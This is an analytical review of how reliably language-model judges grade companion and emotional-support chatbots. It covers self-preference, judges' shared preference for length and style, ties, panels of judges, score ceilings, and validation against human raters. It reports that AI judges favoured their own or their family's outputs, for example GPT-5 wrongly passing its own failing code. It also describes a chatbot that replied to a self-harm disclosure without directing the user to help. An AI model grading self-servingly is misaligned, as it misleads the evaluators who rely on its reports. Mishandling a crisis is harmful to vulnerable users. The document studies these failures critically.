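Teams often use one company's models both to write a chatbot's replies and to grade them, as in ES-MemEval, where GPT-4o gave its own conversations 5.00. High marks from a related model don't prove favouritism, because the replies may be good, or judges from every company may score that model's style highly. A team can avoid favouritism by using a judge from another company, but that won't help if every commercial judge scores the same style highly.

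### Group chats that people and judges ranked differently

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) studied casual group chats among three invented characters, such as a retired librarian who collects stamps. Six models each wrote one chat on each of ten topics, including recipes and planning a heist. Each chat had 12 turns, and the prompt asked for no more than 20 words per turn. Comparing every model with every other on each topic gives 150 pairs of chats.

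Eight graduate students compared pairs of chats without knowing which model had written them. For each pair, they chose which chat was more natural, which was more engaging and which was better overall, or called a tie. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B did the same as judges. Samanta and colleagues report agreement over 319 pairwise comparisons, which are probably individual human verdicts, about two for each of the 150 pairs.

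On overall preference, the kappa between two human raters was 0.29. Between a human rater and a model judge, it was lower, at 0.11 for Llama, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemini. Two model judges agreed far more closely, with an average kappa of 0.68.

The table shows how often each model's chats won.

| Model that wrote the chat | Humans | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
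| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

As a judge, GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1 in all of GPT-5.1's 50 comparisons, while people preferred it in 44%. Part of this gap comes from ties, which don't count as wins. The six models' win rates average 39% with human raters, who called many ties, and 50% with each judge. But people rated four of the models almost equally, and no judge did.

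GPT-5.2's perfect score for GPT-5.1 is weak evidence of self-preference, though Samanta and colleagues describe it as such, because judges from other model families also rated GPT-5.1 highly. Gemini 3 Flash gave it only two fewer wins than GPT-5.2 did, and the Llama judge put it first. Those two judges gave GPT-5.1 an average of 91%, so at most 9 points of GPT-5.2's 100% are specific to the judge from its own family. The same calculation gives 6 points for the Llama judge and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash, which gave Gemini 3 Pro 84% where the other judges averaged 55%. With 50 comparisons per model, only Gemini 3 Flash's excess is large enough to take seriously as self-preference, and even that judge ranked GPT-5.1 above Gemini 3 Pro.

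### A style that all the judges like

To find out why the judges liked GPT-5.1, Samanta and colleagues put one GPT-5.1 speaker into a group with two Llama speakers. They compared these mixed chats with chats written entirely by Llama, using the same ten topics and characters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both preferred the mixed chat on all ten topics. Both also preferred chats written entirely by GPT-5.1 to the mixed chats on all ten, so their preference rose with the share of GPT-5.1 turns.

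The human ratings don't support the explanation that GPT-5.1 is simply a better conversationalist. When people compared the mixed chat with the Llama chat, they preferred the mixed chat 37.5% of the time and the Llama chat 33.3% of the time, and called the rest ties. They split evenly between the mixed chat and the GPT-5.1 chat. Judging by the percentages, there were only 24 votes in the first comparison and 21 in the second, so the test may have missed a mild preference, but a preference as strong as the judges' would have shown up.

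In the other test, Samanta and colleagues shuffled the turns of GPT-5.1 chats, so that answers no longer followed questions. They compared these shuffled chats with coherent ones by Qwen 3 30B. Both judges preferred the shuffled chats 10 to 0.

This doesn't establish that the judges fail to detect shuffling. Human raters also rated Qwen's chats lowest, nobody collected human votes on the shuffled chats, and short turns in a rambling chat may still read fairly well after shuffling. Comparing each shuffled chat with its own original would have been a cleaner test. *Style over Substance*, a workshop version of the work, calls the judges "style classifiers" but adds that they can detect extreme topic drift. The shuffling test does show that the judges gave coherence too little weight to outweigh whatever counted against Qwen's chats.

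Length is probably a large part of the style. Across the six models, average turn length explained 51% to 94% of the variation in win rates, depending on the judge, although the prompt told the judges not to be biased by length. Six models are too few to separate length from other features of an assistant's writing, such as formality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports a similar difference between people and judges in a 2026 comparison. Judges' ratings of how wordy a reply was correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, while human ratings correlated at 0.44.

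If judges favoured their own model families, judges from different companies would disagree about which model is best. In the group chats, the judges mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with human raters. Excluding models from a judge's own family, as Badawi and colleagues partly did, protects against self-preference but not against preferences that judges share. A judge from another company would also have ranked GPT-5.1 first.

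These results may not carry over to companion chatbots. The chats had three machine-written characters and no real user, and each speaker saw only the last five turns. In a group of friends, a short interruption can be better than a polished reply, but someone asking for support may want a fuller one. The human raters were also outsiders who agreed only modestly with one another. A team can easily repeat the mixed-speaker test on its own material by replacing some of a chatbot's replies with another model's and asking human raters and model judges to compare the versions.

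### Ties

People called a tie in 21% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash never did, and Llama did once, even though they were prompted to consider a tie when the chats were close. Samanta and colleagues see this as a major cause of the low agreement, a claim that can be checked against the published figures.

The judges' exact agreement with people was between 46% and 49%. Samanta and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but there were three possible verdicts. If people call ties 21% of the time and the judge never does, random choices would match in about $0.79 \times 0.5 = 39.5\%$ of cases. For the Llama judge, this gives

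$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.46 - 0.395}{1 - 0.395} \approx 0.11$$

as published. Now suppose that a judge never called a tie but always agreed with people who had a preference. Its exact agreement would be 79% and its kappa about 0.65. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from choosing different winners. When a person had a preference, the judges shared it only about 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4 in MT-Bench.

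The procedure may also have hidden some uncertainty. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if the verdicts conflicted, a majority over three runs could decide the result. The usual swap rule would have counted such conflicts as ties.

People call more ties when the systems are similar. In Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% per pair of models, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The 21% tie rate in the group chats is therefore not unusual.

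Not all judges avoid ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models that compared the relevance of search results called ties in about 24% to over 45% of cases. The grading format also affects how often judges call ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge gave two responses the same score in 67% of pairs when it rated them separately, but called only 3.9% ties when it compared them directly. When the separate scores tied but one response was better by the study's reference standard, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Forcing a choice can therefore reveal real differences that separate scores miss, but it also lets a small bias decide between equally good responses.

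### Self-preference when the answer stays the same

To separate self-preference from quality, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had different judges rank the same answer. Eight current models answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For one answer, the measure of self-preference is

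$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} r_k - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and the $r_k$ are the ranks from the other seven judges. A positive value means that the writer ranked its answer closer to first place than the others did. Because the answer is the same, its quality can't produce the difference.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The results for four of them show why other measures can mislead. The average ranks in this table were calculated from the published win rates and rank differences.

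| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the others | Self-preference in places | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |

A judge's win rate for its own answers can be a misleading measure of self-preference, because it also depends on how good those answers are. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also preferred them. Qwen's win rate for its own answers doesn't suggest self-preference, but it ranked those weak answers higher than the other judges did. Scores on a fixed scale can also mislead, because a strict judge can favour its own answers without giving them high scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers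 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above those of almost every other model.

Hiding the writers' names did little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, it fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges seem to respond to something in the text. Ranking without a rubric also made hardly any difference.

The models also played doctors in 200 simulated consultations, with a model from a different company as the patient. Self-preference was smaller there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with the length of the conversation. Doubling the length of a model's part was associated with a much larger gain of 1.7 to 3.0 places, even after accounting for which model wrote it. Longer consultations may contain more useful questions, so this may not all be bias, but it suggests that a preference shared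 by the judges can affect rank more than self-preference does.

Comparing judges on the same answer doesn't show which judge is right. If GPT-5.6 Sol has accurate information about a drug that the other models lack, it will include that information in its answer and then rank the answer higher than they do. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished their comparison with physicians, so some of the measured self-preference could be correct judgement.

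*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that a program can check. Judges decided whether code would pass a test or whether a text followed an instruction, such as using no commas. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. On the instruction tasks, however, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own output.

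They also examined HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed grading criteria. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100, after correction for its general leniency. The standard was a majority vote of five other models, so a preference shared by those models would not count as an error. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, which is a reason for caution when using models to grade emotional support.

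A judge may also pass its own faulty code because it can't solve the problem, rather than because it favours its own work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong or inferior answer with how often it chose another model's to the same question. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments was above this baseline, and about half of the tests lost statistical significance. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent preference also disappeared after the analysis controlled for quality and for judges that barely distinguished between answers.

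Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older open models, and the larger ones often kept a clear preference for their own answers. Qwen 2.5 72B, for instance, still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Their result is a good reason to distrust raw self-preference figures, but it doesn't account for the large effects in GPT-5.6.

A judge can favour other models in its family as well as itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used two models of different sizes from each of four open families, so that no judge graded its own text. A family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Controlling for blind human preferences didn't reduce the effect. The usual calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, put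 the bias at 16 points for Qwen and roughly zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. With the answers held fixed, the bias was 7.6 points for both families.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word fragment by word fragment. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove a cause, because predictable text may also be clearer. A proper test would need to vary the predictability of replies without changing their quality.

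### Three companies' models grade each other's support messages

The other experiment, in *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), covers emotional support. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 messages in 20 scripted scenarios about mental health, companionship and coaching. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded every message from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy and crisis handling. The overall score was a weighted average of the six grades.

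Gemini gave messages from its own family an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same messages 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call this difference, 0.99 when calculated from unrounded averages, a self-preference premium. They found no such premium for the other two judges, which scored messages from their own families 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

But Gemini was lenient towards everybody. Its average over all messages was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5.4 mini and 3.67 for Claude, so its general leniency relative to the other two was

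$$4.56 - \frac{4.05 + 3.67}{2} = 0.70$$

Subtracting this from 0.99 leaves 0.29. The same correction changes the result for Claude even more.

| Judge | Own-family score minus other judges' score | General leniency | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.64 | +0.52 |

Claude was much stricter than the other judges in general but hardly stricter on messages from its own family, so by this calculation it favoured its family more than Gemini did. The remainders are slightly too close to zero, because a third of the messages behind each leniency figure came from the judge's own family. Excluding those messages raises Gemini's remainder to about 0.43 and Claude's to about 0.77.

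Even these figures don't prove self-preference, because the scale has a ceiling. The other judges gave the Google model's messages 3.16 but averaged about 4.2 on the rest. Strict and lenient judges have less room to differ over messages that deserve nearly 5 than over weak ones. A lenient judge whose family writes weaker messages will therefore seem to favour them, and so will a strict judge whose family writes stronger ones. Human scores for each family's messages would help separate this effect from self-preference.

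The published human ratings are limited to 201 messages scored by one psychologist, who had also helped to design the grading instrument. The main comparison used 173 of these messages. Keeman and Keeman also have an interest in the result, because the study introduces their own judge, a version of the open model Gemma 4. They trained it on a mixture of the three judges' scores, weighted according to the psychologist's ratings, and acknowledge that this partly builds in its advantage over any single commercial judge.

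### High agreement on tone

Keeman and Keeman report agreement in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were spread over the messages at random. For consistency of tone, alpha was 0.81, the highest of the six qualities. The average ICC between two judges was only 0.28.

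The paper attributes this to the judges giving nearly every message a 4 or 5, which looks like agreement but leaves little variation in the scores. None of the judges had an ICC above 0.07 with the psychologist's tone scores, which supports the suspicion that their high agreement with each other meant little.

Bunching explains the low ICC well, but the high alpha less convincingly. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance and normally falls when scores bunch. The crowded judge in the earlier example, with 90% exact agreement, would have an alpha of −0.03. Claude also scored tone about 0.7 points below Gemini on the messages the psychologist rated. An alpha of 0.81 is hard to reconcile with that difference, so it would be worth recalculating from the individual scores. Either way, a team shouldn't rely on one high agreement figure without checking how often the judges used each score.

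### Averaging several judges

Researchers often average several judges to avoid depending on one. Suppose that judge $j$ gives a conversation of true quality $q$ the score

$$x_j = q + s + b_j + e_j$$

where $s$ is an error that all the judges share, $b_j$ is the judge's own constant bias, and $e_j$ is random error. The average over $k$ judges is

$$\bar{x} = q + s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

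Adding judges reduces the last term if their random errors are independent. It does not change the shared error $s$, and the individual biases cancel only if some judges are too strict where others are too lenient.

Gemini's empathy scores were 0.59 points too lenient compared with the psychologist's, GPT-5.4 mini's were 0.28 too lenient and Claude's were 0.25 too strict. The average of the three judges' scores was still 0.21 points too lenient. It also agreed less with the psychologist's scores (ICC 0.18) than Claude's scores alone did (ICC 0.35), which were the best of the three.

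Averaging the judges' scores can be more dangerous when one judge misses serious failures. Gemini marked 9.7% of responses to a crisis as failures, GPT-5.4 mini 26.7% and Claude 30.8%. In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand, and the chatbot answered warmly without involving the parent who was present or suggesting any other help. Gemini gave the reply 5 for both empathy and crisis handling. The three judges' average was above 3 for crisis handling and above 4 for empathy, although the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

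On advice and on emotional complexity, the judges' average score agreed with the psychologist slightly better than any single judge did. The judges also agreed well on the simpler question of whether a message involved a crisis at all. Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that averaging is unsafe for this kind of grading is therefore slightly too strong. For serious failures, a team could send a conversation to a person whenever any one judge flags it, so that a lenient judge's score can't cancel the warning.

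Shared mistakes limit panels even when no judge is an outlier. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. If judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18. However many such judges a team added, the figure could not exceed 2.6. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. The task is far from dialogue, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on a set of preference comparisons. A team can't identify the best single judge without human labels, however, so a panel may still be safer than an arbitrary choice.

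Panels help against self-preference because only some of the judges belong to any one family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced it but did not eliminate it. Results also depend on the panel's mix of families. When Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across all four families with one in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of results differed.

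Averaging the scores of judges from different companies would not have corrected the group-chat results. GPT-5.1's win rate averaged 94% across the three judges, which came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. This was more than twice its win rate with human raters.

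## Removing the ceiling: difficult simulated users and stricter scales

To remove a score ceiling, a team can give the chatbots harder conversations or change how the judge scores them. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used harder conversations, and GPT-5.4's perfect score for empathy fell to 3.12. Adding judges doesn't remove the ceiling, because if three judges each give two chatbots 5.00, both chatbots still average 5.00.

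### Counsellors play difficult clients

Simulated seekers tend to explain their problem clearly, accept suggestions and feel better within a few turns, so almost any competent chatbot looks good. To learn what makes people hard to help, Yang and colleagues recruited eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology. Each counsellor played difficult clients in conversations with three Chinese-language chatbots, rated each chatbot on ten five-point scales, and gave a 45-minute interview.

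The study identified six kinds of difficult behaviour: signs of serious risk, minimal answers, resistance to help, withholding important facts, unstable emotions, and rigid or extremely negative thinking. The counsellors complained that chatbots gave advice after a single sentence of empathy, took metaphors literally and agreed with the client too readily. In one conversation, a counsellor playing a student mentioned self-harm, and the chatbot apologised that the topic might cause discomfort and asked what else might help the student relax.

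Yang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3.2 simulate these behaviours, except for the signs of risk, which they left out because of models' safety controls. One set of instructions makes the seeker terse, resistant and reluctant to share. A separate emotion controller sets the seeker's mood before each turn, with a 30% chance that the mood has to get worse.

Seventeen systems each talked to a cooperative version and a difficult version of the seeker in the same 50 cases, for up to 20 turns. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on each of the counsellors' ten scales.

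### From 5.00 to 3.12

With difficult seekers, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.12 for empathy and 3.04 for personalisation. Yang and colleagues report these as drops of 37.6% and 39.2%, so the scores with cooperative seekers must have been

$$\frac{3.12}{1-0.376} \approx 5.00 \qquad \frac{3.04}{1-0.392} \approx 5.00$$

A table in the paper's appendix confirms both figures. The table below shows scores for eight of the systems, first with cooperative seekers and then with difficult ones.

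| System | Empathy | Personalisation | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 → 3.12 | 5.00 → 3.04 | 4.88 → 1.52 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 5.00 → 2.82 | 4.90 → 2.54 | 4.94 → 1.50 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 5.00 → 2.76 | 5.00 → 2.52 | 4.98 → 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.00 → 2.28 | 4.94 → 2.16 | 4.76 → 1.10 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 4.44 → 2.04 | 4.04 → 2.00 | 3.24 → 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 4.28 → 2.06 | 3.66 → 1.96 | 3.42 → 1.08 |
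| Qwen3-4B | 3.22 → 2.04 | 2.72 → 1.92 | 2.08 → 1.06 |
| PsyChat | 1.96 → 1.62 | 1.86 → 1.56 | 1.10 → 1.06 |

Four systems had perfect empathy scores with cooperative seekers. With difficult seekers, GPT-5.4 scored significantly higher than Claude and Qwen-3.6-Plus, which both scored significantly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2.

The transcripts suggest that the harder test detected differences in how the models responded when a user objected. In one, a man caught between his mother and his wife asked for practical help. GPT-4o kept recommending that he talk to each of them separately and listen, even after he had said that this was no use. GPT-5.4 also began with a general question, but when he objected, it suggested specific sentences he could say to each of them.

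When scores are near the ceiling, one conversation can determine a system's rank. With cooperative seekers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged exactly 4.92 on five of the ten scales. One conversation scored 1 and 49 scored 5 would produce that average, so one failed conversation, perhaps caused by a technical fault, may have put it below the leaders. With difficult seekers, it came second for empathy, at 2.88.

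However, the harder test hid differences between the weaker systems. SoulChat2.0 scored 1.22 points higher than Qwen3-4B on empathy with cooperative seekers, but both scored 2.04 with difficult ones. Across all 17 systems, the range of empathy scores shrank from 3.04 points to 1.66. On mood improvement, twelve systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.14, so at least 43 of each system's 50 conversations got the lowest possible score. A team that doesn't know how good its chatbot is should therefore use seekers of several difficulty levels.

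### What lowered the scores

The simulator itself causes some of the fall in scores. Yang and colleagues' rubric gives the lowest engagement score when the user clearly wants to end the conversation, and they instruct their simulated users to participate less. When they gave seekers only the low-engagement instructions, SoulChat2.0's engagement score fell from 3.66 to 2.04.

The emotion controller had an even larger effect. By itself, it lowered SoulChat2.0's empathy score from 4.44 to 2.16, nearly as far as the full simulator did (2.04). The controller worsens the seeker's mood at random, with a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a conversation with ten seeker turns. Its instructions then require it to attribute the change to a fault in the chatbot's latest reply, such as being dismissive or missing the point, even if the reply was good.

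The judge may also have read that blame. In the printed Chinese prompt, the conversation given to the judge includes notes describing the seeker's emotions as well as the seeker's words. The cooperative seeker has no emotion controller, so the judge probably saw these notes only in the difficult conversations. A note that the seeker feels brushed off is a strong hint to lower the empathy score. Rescoring the same conversations without the notes would show how much they affect the scores.

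Scores also fell for qualities that shouldn't depend much on the seeker's mood. GPT-5.4's consistency score went from 5.00 to 4.32 and its human-likeness score from 5.00 to 4.18. The model may have become more repetitive under pressure, but a halo effect could also explain the drop, if the judge lowered every score because the seeker was unhappy.

Scores also depend on which model simulates the user. SoulChat2.0 got 2.62 for empathy when GPT-4o played the difficult seeker and 1.68 when Qwen3-8B did. Comparisons between chatbots that faced the same simulator are therefore safer than claims about how well any of them handles difficult people.

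Even those comparisons can favour a system trained on the simulator. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a mixture of cooperative and difficult dialogues in which GPT-5.4 played the supporter. With new cooperative seekers, it matched GPT-5.4's 5.00 for both empathy and personalisation. With difficult seekers, it scored 2.80 and 2.78, below GPT-5.4 but above Claude 4.6 Sonnet. These scores may reflect real skill at personal support, but the model had also trained on the same kind of seeker used in the test and copied the style of the system the judge rated highest.

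### Experts rated different conversations

A wider spread of scores shows that the scale can register differences, but people have to confirm that the judge scored those differences correctly. Yang and colleagues correlated the judge's average scores with the counsellors' for the eight systems that both rated.

| Scale | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.76 |
| Human-likeness | 0.71 |
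| Personalisation | 0.70 |
| Engagement | 0.66 |
| Adaptive strategies | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.55 |
| Consistency | 0.33 |
| Empathy | 0.28 |
| Helpfulness | 0.23 |
| Mood improvement | 0.09 |

Only the top two correlations are statistically significant, and with ten tests on eight systems, even those could be due to chance. The 95% interval for empathy runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. The empathy correlation would be 0.69 without MindChat, which the counsellors ranked second of the eight but the judge scored lowest of all 17 systems. Yang and colleagues attribute the low correlation for mood improvement to the judge's very low scores for every system, which left almost no differences to rank.

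The counsellors and the judge also seem to have scored different conversations. The published correlations for empathy and personalisation can be reproduced exactly from the judge's average scores for the simulated conversations, but the counsellors rated the three conversations per system in which they had played the client. A low correlation could therefore come from the simulator, the judge or the small sample.

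The judge also gave lower scores than the counsellors. For the same eight systems, its average for mood improvement was 1.03, compared with the counsellors' 2.4, and its average for empathy was 1.81, compared with their 2.75. The simulated seekers may have been harsher than the clients the counsellors had in mind, or the judge may have been stricter than the counsellors. Having the judge score the counsellors' own transcripts would help distinguish between these explanations.

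### Stricter instructions and described scores

Changing the judge's instructions takes less work than building a new simulator. The new scores also have to separate conversations that people find different, so a lower average alone doesn't show that the change worked.

The prompt in *ENPMR-Bench* tells GPT-4o to reserve high scores for clearly excellent replies, not merely acceptable ones. Its average empathy scores for four chatbots, each tested in three set-ups, still ranged from 4.16 to 4.91. Human raters using the same criteria on a sample of the replies gave averages from 3.93 to 4.68, so by their standards most of the high scores seem deserved. GPT-4o scored about 0.20 points higher than they did, compared with a gap of 0.82 points in the study with psychiatric experts. The instruction may have helped narrow the gap, but the two studies also used different raters and replies, and the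 paper reports no run without the instruction.

The ENPMR-Bench scores were high on average but still had room to rise. When Qwen-Max was given the most suitable memory instead of choosing one itself, the judge scored its empathy 0.72 points higher and human raters scored it 0.65 higher. DeepSeek-V3, which started highest, gained 0.32 points from the judge and 0.40 from human raters. The judge's gain would be expected to be smaller as scores approach 5, but the difference is slight.

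Another remedy is to describe what each score means. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term companion chatbots, defines every score from 0 to 5 on six qualities of emotional support. A reply that acknowledges the user's emotion but stays generic gets 3 for empathy, while a 5 requires nuanced and deeply attuned support. No system came near the ceiling. GPT-5-mini averaged 2.00 for empathy, and the best system got 37% of the available points across the six qualities.

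The low scores are probably due more to the difficulty of the task than to the descriptions of each score. The chatbots had to detect without prompting that a user needed support, after a history of more than 50 sessions, and GPT-5-mini did so in only 42% of cases. Yang and colleagues also described all five scores on each scale, but Qwen3-Max gave four systems a perfect average for empathy. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with their judge's, so its scores could also be too low.

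Little evidence supports adding more points to the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a five-point scale modestly improved the reliability of judges' scores for conversations, but that a seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further. Detailed instructions made scores vary less when the prompt's wording changed, but hardly improved the judges' ability to tell replies apart. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judges' scores cluster at the ends of graded scales and suggests using fewer points, though it calls this only a partial remedy.

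To test any of these changes properly, a team has to score the same conversations with the old and new instructions and compare both sets of scores with human ratings. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses the first half of this design, varying the number scale while keeping the replies, criteria and judge fixed.

### Counting failures and comparing replies

A judge can also count specific failures instead of giving an overall score. In LifeSide's privacy tasks, each message has a list of facts the chatbot should share and a list of facts it should withhold. Under pressure to reveal private information, GPT-5-mini leaked 43% of the facts it should have withheld, and GPT-5.4-mini leaked 15%. Wu and colleagues also measure how many of the necessary facts each system shared (26% for GPT-5-mini and 20% for GPT-5.4-mini), because a chatbot could avoid every leak by refusing to answer.

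The counsellors' complaints could easily be turned into similar questions, such as whether the chatbot gave advice before asking anything, or whether it asked if the student was safe when the student mentioned self-harm. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks, likewise splits its rubrics into separate criteria, including negative ones. Kumar and colleagues found that narrow questions also tend to produce better agreement with experts. But a chatbot can avoid every listed failure and still be dull or unhelpful, so failure counts also reach a limit once the systems stop making those mistakes.

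Pairwise comparison requires the judge to distinguish between two responses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges scored each response in a pair separately on a five-point scale. Llama 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%, largely because so many scores were tied. Direct comparison can recover some of the differences hidden by ties, and in the earlier best-of-N study it resolved most ties correctly.

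Pairwise comparison would be easy to try on GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which both scored 5.00 for empathy and personalisation with cooperative seekers. It would only rank the two chatbots, not show whether either is good enough. The judge might also choose based on style, as the judges of the group chats seem to have done, so human raters should compare some of the same pairs.

### Is the test too easy or the judge too lenient?

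Before choosing a remedy, a team needs to know whether its score ceiling comes from an easy test or a lenient judge. Three checks help to tell which.

| Check | Result if the test is too easy | Result if the judge is too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Make top-scoring conversations worse | Scores fall | Scores stay near the top |
| Have people rate the same conversations | People also give top scores | People give lower scores |
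| Raise the difficulty | Scores fall | Scores stay high although people see more faults |

A researcher can make a conversation worse by replacing a specific reply with generic sympathy, putting advice before the first question or inserting a false memory. The LoCoMo audit similarly used deliberately wrong answers. Some of the faults should be mild, because a judge may detect an insult but miss a generic reply.

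Existing weak outputs can serve the same purpose. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had open models score human-written reference translations and summaries, then real system outputs for the same kinds of task. Qwen 2.5 32B's average score fell from 4.42 to 3.35, and the standard deviation rose from 0.61 to 1.03. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the scores were high because the material was easy, not because the judge couldn't tell good outputs from bad ones. The fall rules out a judge that gives everything high scores, but a judge that adds half a point to every score would show the same fall.

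Human ratings can reveal such an offset, unless the raters also score everything near the top of the scale. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge gave several systems' lesson activities nearly full marks on some criteria. Teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, but their written comments showed differences between the systems. Raters who give every conversation a 5 should therefore also compare pairs of conversations or explain what could be better. If they can easily name improvements, the rubric's top score may be too easy to earn.

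Giving the same items to another judge also helps. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) did this with solutions to research-level maths problems. Two Qwen3 judges gave scores concentrated near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale for the same solutions, so the difference must have come from the judges. Changing the prompt raised or lowered the GPT-OSS scores but hardly changed the order of the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9.

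A team that raises the difficulty should keep the same judge and rubric, and hide the simulator's private notes from the judge. The seeker should also be free to respond well to a good reply. Otherwise, low scores may reflect the seeker's instructions more than the chatbot's behaviour.

In Yang and colleagues' cooperative conversations, Qwen3-Max gave PsyChat only 1.96 for empathy in the same 50 cases where it gave GPT-5.4 5.00, so it doesn't give every model full marks. Scores also fell when the seekers became difficult, although some of that fall was built in. Easy seekers therefore probably explain much of the ceiling. But the study has no human ratings of the cooperative conversations, so Qwen3-Max may still score fluent replies too highly. Counsellors could rate GPT-5.4's 50 cooperative conversations to show how many of those 5s were deserved.

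## How to validate a judge against human raters

Asking counsellors to rate 50 conversations is a good start, but what a team can learn from the ratings depends on which conversations it picks, who rates them and what it wants to claim. Suppose a team has built two versions of a companion chatbot, one that reads the user's whole history and one that retrieves a few earlier sessions. A judge has scored 500 conversations with each version for memory, personalisation and emotional support, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team wants to publish the averages.

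### Start with the claim

"Our judge is valid" is too vague to test. The evidence the team needs depends on what it wants to say.

| Claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| The retrieval version supports users better | Whether the judge is equally lenient towards both versions |
| The retrieval version averages 4.5 by clinicians' standards | How lenient the judge is |
| The judge can find the conversations that went wrong | How many of the failures that people identify it also flags |

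A judge can be good enough for the first claim and useless for the third. The team also needs separate evidence for each scale. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy on Chinese questions with fixed answers, such as naming an emotion, but the lowest overall rating for its Chinese dialogues. Judges may be just as uneven, and one that reliably spots a wrong date could still be poor at rating how comforting a reply is.

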